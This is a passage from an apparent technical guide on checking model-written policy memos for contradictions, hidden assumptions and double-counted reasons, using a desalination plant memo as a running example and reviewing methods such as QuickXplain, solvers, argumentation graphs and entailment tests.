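A simpler method would do equally well on a list this short. It drops the claims one at a time and puts a claim back if the rest become consistent without it. That also takes nine queries for eight claims, but it takes 201 for 200 claims. QuickXplain would need a few dozen for 200 claims, because the number of queries grows with the size of the conflict but only with the logarithm of the list's length. No method could do much better. A three-claim conflict among 200 claims can be any of 1,313,400 triples, and a yes-or-no answer can't be relied on to rule out more than half of those remaining, so any method needs at least 21 queries in the worst case.

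Finding the smallest set of claims whose removal makes a list consistent is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. No known method is fast on all such problems. QXR uses a greedy approximation, which repeatedly removes the claim that appears in the most remaining conflicts. With ten known conflicts, this removes at most about 3.3 times as many claims as necessary. When there are only a few conflicts, a program can find the smallest set by trying the combinations.

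Removal is the least useful part for someone checking a memo, because claims 3, 4 and 5 are equally good candidates and the search doesn't identify which is wrong. The author model may have misstated the budget or copied an old price for the pipeline. He and colleagues also warn that a conflict can reflect a legitimate disagreement between sources, so automatic removal may suppress valid evidence. A checker should show the judge the three claims and where they appear, and leave the memo unchanged.

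### How QXR performs when the model makes mistakes

He and colleagues tested QXR on lists that averaged about 30 claims. They built some from VitaminC, a dataset based on small factual edits to Wikipedia, and others from FEVER, a dataset of claims that people had checked against Wikipedia. As a baseline, they gave the same models the whole list and asked for the largest consistent part of it.

When asked directly, the models tended to reject far too many claims. On VitaminC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept only 62% of the claims it should have kept, compared with 96% with QXR. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 57% to 97%. Changing the baseline's prompt, for example by asking the model to reason step by step, mostly didn't fix the problem. But QXR usually let slightly more bad claims through. With Sonnet 4.5, the share of kept claims that should have been kept fell from 99.7% to 97.5%. QXR's gains were smaller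 on FEVER, where Opus 4.6 did better without it.

Asking the models directly is a weaker baseline than it looks. A VitaminC list has 28 claims on average and needs about four removals, so a program that removed nothing would score about 0.92 on F1, a measure that combines the two shares and has a maximum of 1. Six of the seven models scored less than that when asked directly. With QXR, all seven scored between 0.96 and 0.98, so the method helps, but less than a comparison with the baseline suggests.

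We also can't tell from these results how well QXR finds the conflicts that motivated it. Every planted conflict in VitaminC is a pair, and the researchers didn't compare QXR with a checker that examines pairs. FEVER's conflicts consist of a false claim and the evidence that refutes it, and finding these is also very different from adding up a budget scattered over forty pages.

If all the model's answers are correct, the claims that remain when QXR finishes are consistent. If some answers may be wrong, He and colleagues can prove only that the remaining claims include none of the conflicts that QXR extracted.

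Suppose the model doesn't add up the prices in query 4 of the table and answers "consistent". QuickXplain then includes claim 6, the list of options, in the conflict. Even if all the later answers are correct, it returns claims 3, 4, 5 and 6, and QXR may delete the list of options to fix the budget. A mistake in query 1 is worse, because the search never starts. If each answer has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all nine are right is only 63%.

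A checker can catch some of these errors by testing the reported conflict again, then testing it with each claim left out in turn. If claims 3, 4 and 5 are still inconsistent without claim 6, then claim 6 doesn't belong in the conflict. Checking these four claims takes only five more queries, which a different model could answer. He et al. asked each question only once and left the use of several models to future work.

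QuickXplain also assumes that inconsistency is monotone, meaning that adding claims never makes an inconsistent set consistent. This assumption is harder to satisfy because it holds in logic but not always in a model's reading of English. In the policies that As Sami and colleagues searched, most of the false alarms disappeared when the model received more text. A checker should therefore build exceptions and withdrawals into the claims before searching.

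### Letting a solver do the test

A language model may slip when it adds up a budget. A solver won't, provided that somebody has translated the claims into formulas. Claims 3 to 5 become:

- plant = 300
- pipeline = 150
- plant + pipeline ≤ 400

No values make all three true, so the claims conflict. QuickXplain works with any yes-or-no test of consistency, so a solver can replace the model in the search. The solver's answers about the formulas are reliable, but the formulas may still misrepresent the memo, as they often did in the study of contracts.

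Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, trained models to write such formulas and run them through a solver called Z3. Their procedure tests the premises on their own before anything else. If the premises can't all be true, it reports that they are inconsistent. Otherwise, the solver tries adding the statement in question to the premises, and then tries adding its negation instead. There are three possible results:

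- If only the statement is compatible with the premises, the premises entail it.
- If only the negation is compatible, the premises contradict the statement.
- If both are compatible, the premises leave the question open.

A solver may also find that neither the statement nor its negation is compatible with the premises, but only if somebody skipped the initial test. The statement is either true or false, so if the premises can't all be true either way, they contradict each other.

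Skipping the test can be seriously misleading, because an argument with inconsistent premises is valid whatever its conclusion. If a reconstruction of the memo uses claims 3, 4 and 5 as premises, a solver that tests only validity will accept any recommendation.

GAAR, the reconstruction engine described earlier, could make matters worse because it deletes premises that the proof doesn't use. The three budget claims are enough to prove the conclusion, so the solver might delete all of the memo's actual reasons for the plant. The judge learns very little from a verdict of "valid" until the solver has confirmed that the premises can all be true together.

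Training makes models better at using a solver. Ganguly and colleagues tested a small model on problems from 37 benchmarks, with four attempts at each problem. Training raised the share of problems it got right on all four attempts from 64% to 92%. The problems had known answers, though, and a correct answer doesn't prove that the model's formulas accurately represented the text.

### Attacking an inference instead of a claim

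Claim 1 of the memo says long-range rainfall forecasts are too unreliable to plan on, yet claim 2 relies on one for year fifteen. A solver would not flag this pair, because both claims can be true at once. LegalWiz and CLASH planted conflicts over details such as numbers, deadlines and permissions, but none in which one claim weakens the reasoning behind another, so their results don't measure how often a checker would notice this fault.

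The philosopher John Pollock provides the distinction we need in *Defeasible Reasoning*. Reasoning is defeasible if it gives good grounds for a conclusion without guaranteeing it, so new information can overturn the conclusion while all the premises remain true. Pollock calls such information a defeater. Suppose you have seen many swans, all white, and conclude that all swans are white. Then Herbert, an ornithologist, tells you that some are not. His statement is a rebutting defeater because it is a reason to think your conclusion is false.

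Now Simon, whom you trust, tells you that Herbert is incompetent. This isn't evidence that all swans are white, since Herbert may have been right by accident. But you no longer have a good reason to believe what he told you. Simon's remark is an undercutting defeater, which undermines the step from a reason to a conclusion but leaves open whether the conclusion is true.

Claim 1 undercuts claim 2 in the same way. It removes the forecast as a reason for building, but gives no reason to think that rainfall will hold up or that the city has enough water. A rebutting defeater would be, for example, a survey showing that the city's existing wells will last a century.

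The difference affects what the author model has to repair. Claims 3, 4 and 5 are equally suspect, but undercutting works in only one direction, so claim 1 is a reason to distrust the inference in claim 2 but not the reverse. The author model can either withdraw claim 1 or find a reason for the new supply that doesn't depend on a long-range forecast, perhaps population growth.

Undercutting is also different from strict self-refutation, in which a thesis is inconsistent when applied to itself. For example, if "No statement is true" were true, it would be a true statement. Philosophers have long made this charge against relativism, roughly the view that nothing is true or justified except relative to some standpoint. *Pragmatic Reflexivity In Self-defeating And Self-justifying Expressions* (2006) traces the charge back at least to Plato's *Theaetetus*. A strictly self-refuting claim is a minimal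 conflict with one member, so an ordinary search for contradictions can find it. Claim 1 is not self-refuting, because it is about rainfall forecasts but is not one itself.

### Self-attack in argumentation graphs

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gives a method for deciding which arguments to accept when some attack others. Each argument is a point in a graph, and an arrow from A to B means that A attacks B. A cautious reader first accepts every argument that has no attackers. The reader then adds any argument whose attackers are each attacked by an accepted argument, and repeats this step until no more can be added. Dung calls the result the grounded extension.

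In the memo, argument A is that the city needs a new supply because forecasts show less rain in year fifteen. Objection B is that nobody can plan on such forecasts. B attacks A and has no attackers, so the reader accepts B and not A. If page 30 then adds argument C, that a new regional forecast has proved accurate over fifteen years, C attacks B. The reader accepts C, and then A as well, because C attacks A's only attacker. Rebutting an objection late in a text can therefore restore a conclusion that an earlier page had undermined.

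*Notes on Abstract Argumentation Theory* (2018) defines a self-attacking argument as one that is among the arguments it attacks. In one of the proofs, Dung uses the smallest possible example, a graph with a single argument and an arrow from it to itself. An acceptable set of arguments must be free of internal attacks, so no acceptable set can contain this argument, and a reader of the graph has nothing to accept.

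Whether the memo contains a self-attacking argument depends on how the checker divides the memo into arguments. If the checker treats the whole case about rainfall as one argument, with claim 1 as one of its premises, the argument attacks itself and the reader rejects all of it. If the checker separates A from B, the reader rejects only the inference and keeps claim 1. Dung's theory can't settle which division is right, because it doesn't represent what is inside an argument. The finer division is usually more helpful, since it shows the judge which part of the memo is still usable.

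Self-attacking arguments can also cause problems elsewhere. Suppose the memo cites a consultancy's review that concludes that consultancies' reviews are unreliable. Pollock discusses arguments with this structure. We should still believe that the review contains this conclusion, but the conclusion undermines our only reason for accepting it, so we shouldn't accept it on the review's authority.

In Dung's graph, however, the argument against consultancies attacks itself and every other argument in the memo that relies on a consultancy's review. If nothing else attacks it, none of those arguments is in the grounded extension, even though the only objection to them defeats itself. That seems too harsh, so a checker could report self-attacking arguments separately and then recompute the result without them.

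### Applying a premise to the text that contains it

The graph is only useful once somebody has found the attacks. For self-undermining premises, a checker can look for them by applying each general premise to the text's own claims and sources:

1. List the general premises about kinds of evidence, methods, sources or statements. Claim 1 is one of these because it covers all rainfall forecasts beyond five years, whoever made them.
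2. For each general premise, find everything in the text that it covers, including cited sources and the premise itself.
3. Write out what the premise implies about each of these things.
4. See whether the conclusion still has support without the evidence and inferences that the premise rules out.
5. Look for a passage in which the author withdraws the premise or gives a reason for an exception.

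If ten of a memo's 200 claims are general premises of this kind, the test takes about 2,000 comparisons, about a tenth as many as comparing every pair. The checker needs the references as well as the prose, because a memo might say on page 5 that all estimates from companies with a financial interest should be dismissed, then take the plant's price from its manufacturer in a footnote on page 22.

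Applying the test to claim 1 turns up the forecast for year fifteen in claim 2. If claim 1 is true, the city can't plan on that forecast, which is the only reason given in claim 2 for a new supply. Claim 2 is not a general premise about evidence, so the test doesn't apply to it.

The test should continue after it finds the first conflict, because claim 1 may also affect claim 7, which says the plant is the cheapest option over thirty years. The cost of doing nothing depends on how often the city runs short of water, and therefore on rainfall in years six to thirty. If the cost comparison uses a rainfall forecast for those years, claim 1 undermines it too.

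The judge still has to read closely. The author model might have argued that the city needs a new supply because nobody can tell how much rain will fall in fifteen years. Claim 1 would then support the case for the plant, because the argument would rest on uncertainty, not on the forecast. A checker that matched only the topic and the number of years would wrongly report a contradiction.

The verification principle is a famous case from philosophy where the test reveals a problem but people still disagree about whether it is a fault. The logical empiricists, whose movement began in Vienna in the 1920s, proposed that a sentence is meaningful only if observation could in principle count for or against it, or if it is true or false purely because of what its words mean. Critics applied this principle to itself. No observation seems to bear on it, and it doesn't look true simply because of what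 "meaningful" means, since people ordinarily find plenty of untestable sentences meaningful. The principle therefore appears to be meaningless by its own standard.

Some defenders of the principle reply that it is a definition, which replaces the loose everyday notion of "meaningful" with a more precise one. A definition is true because of what its words mean, so the principle passes its own test. They adopt it because it is useful for separating sentences that science can work with from those it can't. Some add that the critics confuse two levels of language, since the principle is about the sentences of a scientific language and isn't one of them.

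The reply weakens the empiricists' argument against metaphysics, because someone who values metaphysics can decline the definition. The empiricists can't then accuse that person of talking nonsense in the ordinary sense of the word, and can only argue that their definition is more useful. A judge who received this case from a checker would have to decide whether the text offers the principle as a definition or uses it as a discovery about meaning, and many texts do both.

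The model-written memo would still contradict itself if claim 1 were a planning rule the city had adopted rather than a factual claim about forecasts. A rule against planning on forecasts beyond five years would forbid the city to plan on the forecast for year fifteen.

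## Finding unargued assumptions that carry the conclusion

An argument can be free of contradictions and still depend on an unargued assumption. In the desalination memo, claim 7 (the plant is the cheapest option over thirty years) depends on claim 8 (electricity prices stay as they are), which the memo never states. To find such assumptions, a checker has to work out which premises the conclusion needs, including any that the author model left out.

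### Minimal supports

In *Complexity Classifications for logic-based Argumentation*, Creignou, Egly and Schmidt (2013) count a set of premises as a minimal support for a conclusion if the premises are consistent, they entail the conclusion, and no smaller subset of them entails it.

A checker that can find minimal conflicts can also find minimal supports. Since entailing a conclusion amounts to being inconsistent with its denial, Besnard, Grégoire and colleagues (2010), in *MUS-based generation of arguments and counter-arguments*, look for minimal conflicts that contain the denial of the conclusion, then take the denial out. The remaining premises meet all three conditions:

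- They are consistent, because removing any member of a minimal conflict leaves a consistent set.
- They entail the conclusion, because they can't all be true together with its denial.
- None of them is superfluous. If we drop one, the others become consistent with the denial, so they no longer entail the conclusion.

Conversely, adding the conclusion's denial to a minimal support always gives a minimal conflict, so a complete search for these conflicts finds every minimal support.

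For example, suppose the author model accepts that nobody can plan on the rainfall forecast and gives two other reasons for a new water supply:

- A. If the city is going to run short of water, it needs a new supply.
- B. The population will grow by a fifth.
- C. If the population grows by a fifth, the city will run short of water.
- D. The city's largest well has to close.
- E. If the largest well closes, the city will run short of water.
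- F. A neighbouring city opened a desalination plant in 2019.

The statement "the city does not need a new supply" denies the conclusion. It forms one minimal conflict with A, B and C and another with A, D and E. Removing the denial from both conflicts leaves two minimal supports for the conclusion.

| Premise | Minimal supports that contain it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A | Both | Load-bearing |
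| B, C | The one about population | Backup |
| D, E | The one about the well | Backup |
| F | Neither | Idle |

A premise is load-bearing if it belongs to every minimal support, a backup if it belongs to some but not all, and idle if it belongs to none.

Testing whether a premise is load-bearing takes only one entailment check, which is whether the other premises still entail the conclusion without it. If they do, they contain a minimal support that doesn't include the premise. Liberatore proves a similar result in *Redundancy in Logic I* for the clauses that a set of formulas needs to keep its full meaning.

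Telling backup premises from idle ones is harder. Creignou and colleagues report that deciding whether a premise belongs to at least one minimal support is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. This is a level above the NP-complete problems, so a program could still face a hard search even if it got an instant answer to every entailment question. With six premises, the checker can try all 64 combinations, but trying every combination of 400 claims is infeasible.

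Asking a solver for one proof and discarding every premise it doesn't use can make the memo seem more fragile than it is. If the solver finds the proof about population, this method discards D and E along with F, which makes B and C look necessary to the conclusion.

But deleting premises one at a time can make a memo look more robust than it is. The conclusion still follows if either B or D is deleted, but not if both are. The two reasons may also share an assumption. C and E are plausible only if water use per head stays about the same. Once the checker writes this out as a condition of both, it belongs to both minimal supports, so the conclusion depends on it even though it appears in neither reason.

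An idle premise may point to a mistake in the reconstruction. Liberatore notes that redundancy can mean the author considers a point important, or that somebody encoded it wrongly, for instance with the wrong variable names. If a reconstruction uses different symbols for "tariff" and "price per litre" when both mean the same quantity, a premise about the tariff may look idle when it isn't.

The checker also has to resolve contradictions first, because any conclusion follows from inconsistent premises. If the premises include the memo's three conflicting budget claims, the test will mark claim 8 as unnecessary.

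### Deleting a premise and negating it

Some questions on the Law School Admission Test require candidates to identify which of five statements an argument depends on. Teachers tell candidates to negate each statement in turn and check whether the argument still supports its conclusion. If it doesn't, the argument depends on that statement.

In a valid reconstruction, the conclusion still follows after we negate a premise exactly when it still follows after we delete that premise. Suppose the conclusion no longer follows once we delete claim 8. Then the other premises can all be true while the conclusion is false. Claim 8 must be false in any such case, since all the premises together entail the conclusion. So the conclusion doesn't follow if we negate claim 8 instead. Conversely, if the conclusion doesn't follow from the other premises and the negation of claim 8, it doesn't follow from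 the other premises alone.

Negating a premise is still useful, because it leads the checker to ask how false the premise has to be before the conclusion changes. Suppose the plant and its pipeline cost $450 million to build and $15 million a year to run, of which $10 million is for electricity at today's price. Over thirty years that comes to $900 million, ignoring interest. Higher tariffs would cost households and businesses $1,020 million, and doing nothing would cost $1,200 million in water shortages. Only the plant's cost depends on the price of electricity.

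| Average electricity price over thirty years | Plant ($ million) | Higher tariffs ($ million) | Doing nothing ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's price | 900 | 1,020 | 1,200 |
| 20% higher | 960 | 1,020 | 1,200 |
| 40% higher | 1,020 | 1,020 | 1,200 |
| 67% higher (the price doubles after ten years) | 1,100 | 1,020 | 1,200 |
| 100% higher | 1,200 | 1,020 | 1,200 |

The deletion test shows that the conclusion depends on claim 8. Without that claim, the reconstruction includes only that the plant is the cheapest at today's electricity price, and nothing about the future price.

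Claim 8 is false if electricity prices change at all, but the plant is still the cheapest option if they fall or rise by 1%. So without claim 8 the conclusion no longer follows, but it may well be true. On the admission test, "electricity prices stay exactly as they are" would probably be a wrong answer because it is stronger than the argument needs. The memo needs to assume only that the average price stays less than 40% above today's. If that is false, the plant is no longer the single cheapest option and claim 7 is false too. A checker should report this weaker assumption, because the author model could fairly reply to the original that nobody expects prices to stay exactly the same.

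Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* applies a negation test to plans. An assumption counts if its failure would significantly change the plan, so one whose failure only makes the plan more expensive may not count. For example, if electricity costs 20% more, the city pays an extra $60 million but should still build the plant. Planners then look for signposts (early warnings that an assumption is failing), ways to protect the assumption, and ways to prepare for its failure. The city could watch prices in new electricity contracts, sign a long fixed-price contract, or build the plant in two stages.

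Models may be bad at the deletion test because they supply the missing premise themselves. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, studied 53 puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. In 46 of them, at least one question needed a word that appeared in only one example. The researchers deleted the most important example from each puzzle and told the models to abstain if they lacked the information to answer. GPT-5.4 never abstained because of a deletion, and Gemini 3 Flash did so on two puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 11, but it abstained almost as often when a random example was deleted instead.

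The models did better when the researchers gave them the original puzzle with its answers and asked whether the shortened version was still solvable. They recognised between 23 and 33 of the 46 damaged puzzles. Some of the others may still have been solvable, since the researchers looked only for whole words and a solver can sometimes infer a missing word from related ones.

A model that knows a lot about water policy might similarly judge that the memo's conclusion follows without claim 8. To reduce this risk, a checker could ask the model for a case in which the remaining premises are true and the conclusion is false. A judge can easily verify one such case, in which electricity prices double after ten years.

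### Generating the missing premises

These tests need a candidate premise, but an implicit premise isn't in the text. An argument that leaves a premise or its conclusion unstated is called an enthymeme. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, Feng and Hunter (2026) had the language model DeepSeek v3.2 write candidate premises, then tested them using logic.

DeepSeek received a premise and a claim and wrote one to three short steps connecting them. A parser turned each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, and a program turned the graph into a formula. Arguments rarely repeat wording exactly, so the program treated two phrases as equivalent if their numerical representations were similar enough. For example, "a tiger is walking" could match "a tiger is moving". A solver then tested whether the premises entailed the claim.

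The researchers used two datasets, the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT) and ANLI. Each ARCT item has a claim, a reason for it and two candidate implicit premises, only one of which makes the reason support the claim. ANLI consists of very short stories with a gap in the middle. One story begins by saying that Jane teaches piano and ends with her spending the morning drinking coffee and reading. The correct middle is that none of her students had a lesson that day.

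The table gives the share of 250 correct arguments from each dataset that the solver accepted.

| Implicit premise | ARCT | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 49.6% |
| The dataset's own | 29.2% | 52.0% |
| One generated step | 48.0% | 62.4% |
| Two generated steps | 49.6% | 66.0% |
| Three generated steps | 56.0% | 71.6% |

The generated premises clearly helped, but the first two rows suggest the test is unreliable. The solver accepted about half of the ANLI stories with the gap still in them, presumably because the matching was too loose. It also rejected most of the ARCT arguments even when they included the right premise. Longer chains may have scored better partly because they contain more phrases that can match the claim.

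The test was also poor at choosing between candidates. In *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty*, Feng and Bikakis (2026) gave the pipeline pairs of candidates from five datasets, and it tied on 50% to 87% of them. Their improved method scores how strongly the formulas resist the claim, averaged over different ways of matching the phrases. It had far fewer ties, but still picked the right ARCT premise only 51% of the time. A small model trained for natural language inference, which read the sentences without any logic, was right 70% of the time and was the most accurate method on all five datasets. The logical method's advantage is that it records the formulas and matches behind each choice.

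In *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026), Feng and Hunter extended their pipeline to whole arguments, using 112 short texts in which experts had marked which segments support or attack which others. They tested 420 pairs of segments, divided equally between support, attack and no relation, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. Accuracy rose from 43% without implicit premises to 51% with one and 56% with four, then fell slightly with five. However, DeepSeek wrote the premises after being told whether each pair was support or attack, and it wrote none for unrelated pairs. A checker examining a new memo wouldn't have that information, so the results don't show that it could discover which claims support which.

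### Too many ways to fill a gap

One of Feng and Hunter's examples is the argument that landfills are a bad way to handle our trash because they produce a lot of odour. DeepSeek filled the gap in a single step by writing that odour is a negative environmental impact. It also filled it with a longer chain that runs from odour to poor decomposition, then to harmful gases, air pollution, damage to health and inadequate waste management. But somebody who complains about a smell hasn't mentioned gases. If the checker attributes the longer chain to the author and then objects that the gases are harmless, it is attacking a straw man.

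A connecting premise of the form "if the stated premises are true, so is the conclusion", like those GAAR adds to inductive arguments, fills any gap. For the memo, it would be "if the plant is the cheapest at today's electricity price, it is the cheapest over thirty years". This premise gives the judge no reason to believe the conclusion and leaves out the possibility that electricity prices might change.

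Choosing the weakest premise that fills the gap doesn't help, because the connecting premise is always the weakest. It is only the claim that if the stated premises are true, the conclusion is true too. Any other premise that fills the gap, such as the claim that electricity prices stay as they are, guarantees the conclusion when combined with the stated premises, so it entails the connecting premise. The connecting premise also passes the deletion test. A checker that accepted it would report an assumption that the conclusion depends on at every step that isn't strictly valid, which includes most steps in a policy memo.

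One remedy is charity, which means choosing the premise that makes the argument as strong as possible. Charity favours the assumption that electricity will cost less than 40% more on average, because it is much easier to defend than constant prices. But the checker may then repair the argument without telling anyone. The author model may have used a single price in its table without accounting for future changes, and the checker should tell the judge so.

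Another is plausibility, which means choosing a premise that the author probably believed and readers would probably accept. This works for routine gaps but may hide the assumptions that most need attention. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) describes a study of Italian election slogans that implied contestable claims, such as that the Left would introduce property taxes. Voters mostly let these claims pass when the slogans only implied them, but found them implausible when pilot versions stated them outright.

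Pastor and Oostdijk propose using argument schemes, the common patterns of everyday reasoning that the philosopher Douglas Walton and others have catalogued. In one scheme, the argument from position to know, a source in a position to know about a subject asserts something about it, so the assertion is probably true. If the memo argues that the plant will last thirty years because its manufacturer says so, the scheme shows that the missing premise is that the manufacturer is in a position to know. That premise is specific enough to investigate, whereas "if the manufacturer says it, it's true" only restates the inference.

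In one annotation procedure, an annotator identifies the argument's pattern, fills its slots from the text and writes out whatever is missing. The annotator uses entailment only to check that nothing else is missing. The guidelines exclude conditionals that restate the inference without adding a meaningful generalisation, and a checker could adopt the same rule.

Even with these constraints, people often disagree. Pastor and Oostdijk applied the procedure to 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 and immigration, with at least three annotators for each tweet. In the final labels, 439 tweets had an implicit premise and 63 an implicit conclusion. Agreement on whether anything was implicit averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It varied widely between groups of annotators, apparently because of who was in the group rather than the tweets. Annotators found the work exhausting and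 reported that the quality of their annotations dropped after about two hours.

Some of the disagreement was legitimate, because one tweet can contain several arguments and a reader may reasonably reconstruct any of them. This is a reason for a checker to offer the judge several candidate premises. The annotators found it much easier to assess someone else's reconstruction than to write their own.

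### The ARCT episode

A model can pick the right implicit premise without understanding the argument. In 2018, Ivan Habernal and colleagues released ARCT, a test of picking the right premise, on which guessing scores 50% and untrained people score about 80%. By 2019, the language model BERT had reached 77%, which looked like near-human skill at a task that requires commonsense reasoning.

Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao then showed that BERT was exploiting surface cues. Certain words, especially "not", appeared more often in the right candidate than in the wrong one. BERT scored up to 71% when given only the two candidates, without the reason or the claim, even though the candidates alone don't show which premise the argument needs.

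They also built a version of the test in which the cues were useless. For each argument, they added a copy with the claim negated, which made the wrong candidate the right one. Every candidate was now right once and wrong once, so its wording no longer helped predict whether it was right. BERT's best score fell to 53%.

A high score on the original ARCT is still weak evidence, even though today's models are far more capable than BERT. That includes the 70% score in Feng and Bikakis's comparison, although that model was trained on general inference data and had less opportunity to learn this test's cues.

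The same method works for testing a checker. A reviewer asks it which assumption the memo needs to conclude that the plant is the cheapest, then asks again with the conclusion negated. If the answer is constant electricity prices both times, the checker is probably responding to the topic rather than the inference.

### Unargued, or simply common ground?

Once the checker has identified a specific assumption that the conclusion depends on, it must check whether the memo argues for it. *Audit-of-Understanding* (2025) includes a prompt for a similar task in mathematical reasoning, in which a model labels each assumption as supported or missing and gives a short reason, using only what the question states or clearly implies. For the memo, the model would need the whole text, including the appendices. The cost table uses today's electricity price for all thirty years without justifying it, so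 the model should label that assumption "missing".

The label alone isn't enough, because it would also apply to the harmless assumption that the sea will still be there. But an author leaving something unstated doesn't show that readers accept it. Pastor and Oostdijk cite an analysis of tweets by four political leaders, who regularly presented contested claims as if everyone already accepted them.

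The simplest test is to write the assumption out and show it to the people who will use the memo. If the city's finance director reads "electricity will cost less than 40% more on average over the next thirty years" and asks how anyone knows, the memo needs to argue for it. The assumption about the sea needs no argument, because nobody will ask for evidence of it. The city's past electricity bills would also help, because they show whether prices have risen that much before.

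The memo also assumes that the city should choose the cheapest option. A finance committee might consider that too obvious to mention, but people who fish near the plant's outflow might not. A checker can't decide whose view counts, so when it reports such an assumption, it should name the readers likely to dispute it.

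## Finding options and reasons that are counted twice

A weak argument can look strong because it counts something twice, even when all its assumptions are defended. Claim 6 of the desalination memo counts "higher water tariffs" and "charging households more per litre" as two options, but they are the same policy. Evidence, and even the conclusion, can also be counted twice.

### What double counting does to a decision

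Listing one option under two names can change which option wins a vote. Suppose nine councillors choose from the memo's list, and four want the plant while five want to charge more for water. If those five split three to two between the two names for charging more, the plant wins with four votes, although most of the council preferred the other option.

One option can also contain another. If the memo listed "raise the tariff" and "raise the tariff in summer only", the second would be one way of doing the first. The two aren't alternatives, because the best way of raising the tariff can't be worse than the summer version. A cost for "raise the tariff" means little unless it's clear which version was costed.

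A memo double-counts evidence when it presents one finding as several independent reasons. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it.

Suppose an engineer thinks the odds are 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%) that the city's largest well will have to close. A hydrologist then reports that it will. This report is four times as likely if the well has to close as if it doesn't, so its likelihood ratio is 4. The engineer multiplies the odds by this ratio and gets 4 to 4, or a probability of 50%. Now suppose the memo also cites a newspaper article that only repeats the hydrologist's report. If the engineer mistook the article for a second report and multiplied by 4 again, the odds would be 16 to 4, or a probability of 80% when it should be 50%.

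An argument is circular if one of its premises restates the conclusion. "The city should build the plant because building it is the right thing for the city to do" is valid, since every claim entails itself, but it gives a doubter no reason to change their mind.

### Comparing the wording

The simplest way to look for duplicates is to compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar content usually get similar numbers. The checker embeds every option or reason, calculates the cosine similarity of each pair (1 is the maximum, and unrelated texts score close to 0), and flags any pair above a threshold such as 0.8.

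The similarity score depends heavily on wording. Frias (*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, 2026) found that an instruction to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness scored 0.96 against an instruction to administer it. That is above the 0.95 threshold at which a filter in LangChain, a software toolkit for building AI applications, discards a document as redundant.

People usually reverse a sentence's meaning by changing a word or two, but they often restate it in new words. Frias compared reversals that kept most of the original words with restatements that replaced most of them, using nine embedding setups on two tasks. In 13 of the 18 tests, every reversal scored as more similar to the original than every restatement did. The best embedding models separated the two fairly well when both shared the same number of words with the original, though Frias had only ten pairs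 of each kind per task.

The memo's duplicate restates the same option in new words. "Raise the tariff" shares no words with "charge households more per litre", but differs from "lower the tariff" by one word. A checker with a similarity threshold could easily flag the opposites and miss the duplicate.

### Testing whether each statement entails the other

Two statements are equivalent if each entails the other. Researchers use this test to calculate semantic entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about an answer. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) gives the procedure:

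1. Ask the model the same question several times.
2. Take the answers one by one. If an answer and a member of an existing group entail each other, add the answer to that group. Otherwise, start a new group.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, which is high if the answers are spread over many of them.

A checker needs only the grouping step, applied to a memo's options or reasons. If one option entails another but not the reverse, the first is a special case of the second. For example, "the city raises the tariff in summer" entails "the city raises the tariff", but the second does not entail the first.

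For a long list of claims, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) tests each claim only against those with the most similar embeddings, much as the searches for contradictions did. This shortcut misses duplicates worded so differently from the original that their embeddings aren't similar enough to be tested. A memo usually has few enough options to compare every pair.

Entailment models also make mistakes. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) gave them pairs of correct answers to the same question, one short and one wordy, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. The entailment models gave these pairs an average score of only 0.29, while an embedding model gave pairs of contradictory answers an average of 0.91. The researchers then trained an embedding model to read each answer with the question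 and judge whether two answers give the same fact. This model improved existing uncertainty measures in 120 of 126 comparisons.

The two options in claim 6 of the memo entail each other only because the tariff in this city is the price households pay per litre. The checker has to include that fact in the test, or even a perfect entailment model will correctly classify the options as different.

### Mapping many arguments to a few reasons

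A long memo may also express one reason in many ways. *From Arguments to Key Points* (Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues, 2020) introduced key point analysis, which maps a large collection of arguments to a short list of key points and records how many arguments express each one. The researchers found that a few key points per topic usually cover the vast majority of arguments. In the memo, "the plant protects us from drought", "the taps will run when the reservoir is low" and "we will no longer depend on rain" could all map to one point.

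The researchers worked with arguments from many people, so the counts showed how common each view was. A memo has one author, so its counts show only how often the author model repeated itself. These counts can help a checker find repetition, but a judge shouldn't treat them as a measure of support.

Lists of key points can contain duplicates too. Shi and Cocarascu (2026), in *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, asked annotators to reduce such lists to the smallest set that preserved every distinct idea. The annotators kept only 52.5% of the key points in a standard benchmark, but 95.2% of those written by the model Qwen3-235B.

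Some of these cuts went too far for our purpose. On mandatory child vaccination, one annotator merged "necessary to prevent diseases spreading" into "saves lives". Preventing spread is one way to save lives, but a vaccine could also save lives by protecting only the people who receive it. Evidence that a vaccine doesn't stop transmission would therefore refute the first reason but not the second. A checker should record that one reason is part of another and keep both in the list.

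### Comparing what the options do

Comparing options by their actions and consequences is more reliable than comparing their sentences. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with research proposals. One model summarises each proposal under five headings, including problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A second model then decides separately for each heading whether two proposals match.

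One of their examples shows why the headings help. Some language models consist of many components called experts and keep only some of them in fast memory, so fetching the others slows the model down. A human-written paper proposes training the model to reuse experts that are already loaded. A model-written proposal leaves the model unchanged, predicts which experts it will need, and fetches them in advance. These are different ideas because they take different approaches to the same problem.

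Applied to claim 6, the method gives this table:

| Option | What the city does | Effect on water supply | Effect on water use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plant | Builds a plant and a pipeline | More water | Little or none | Construction and electricity |
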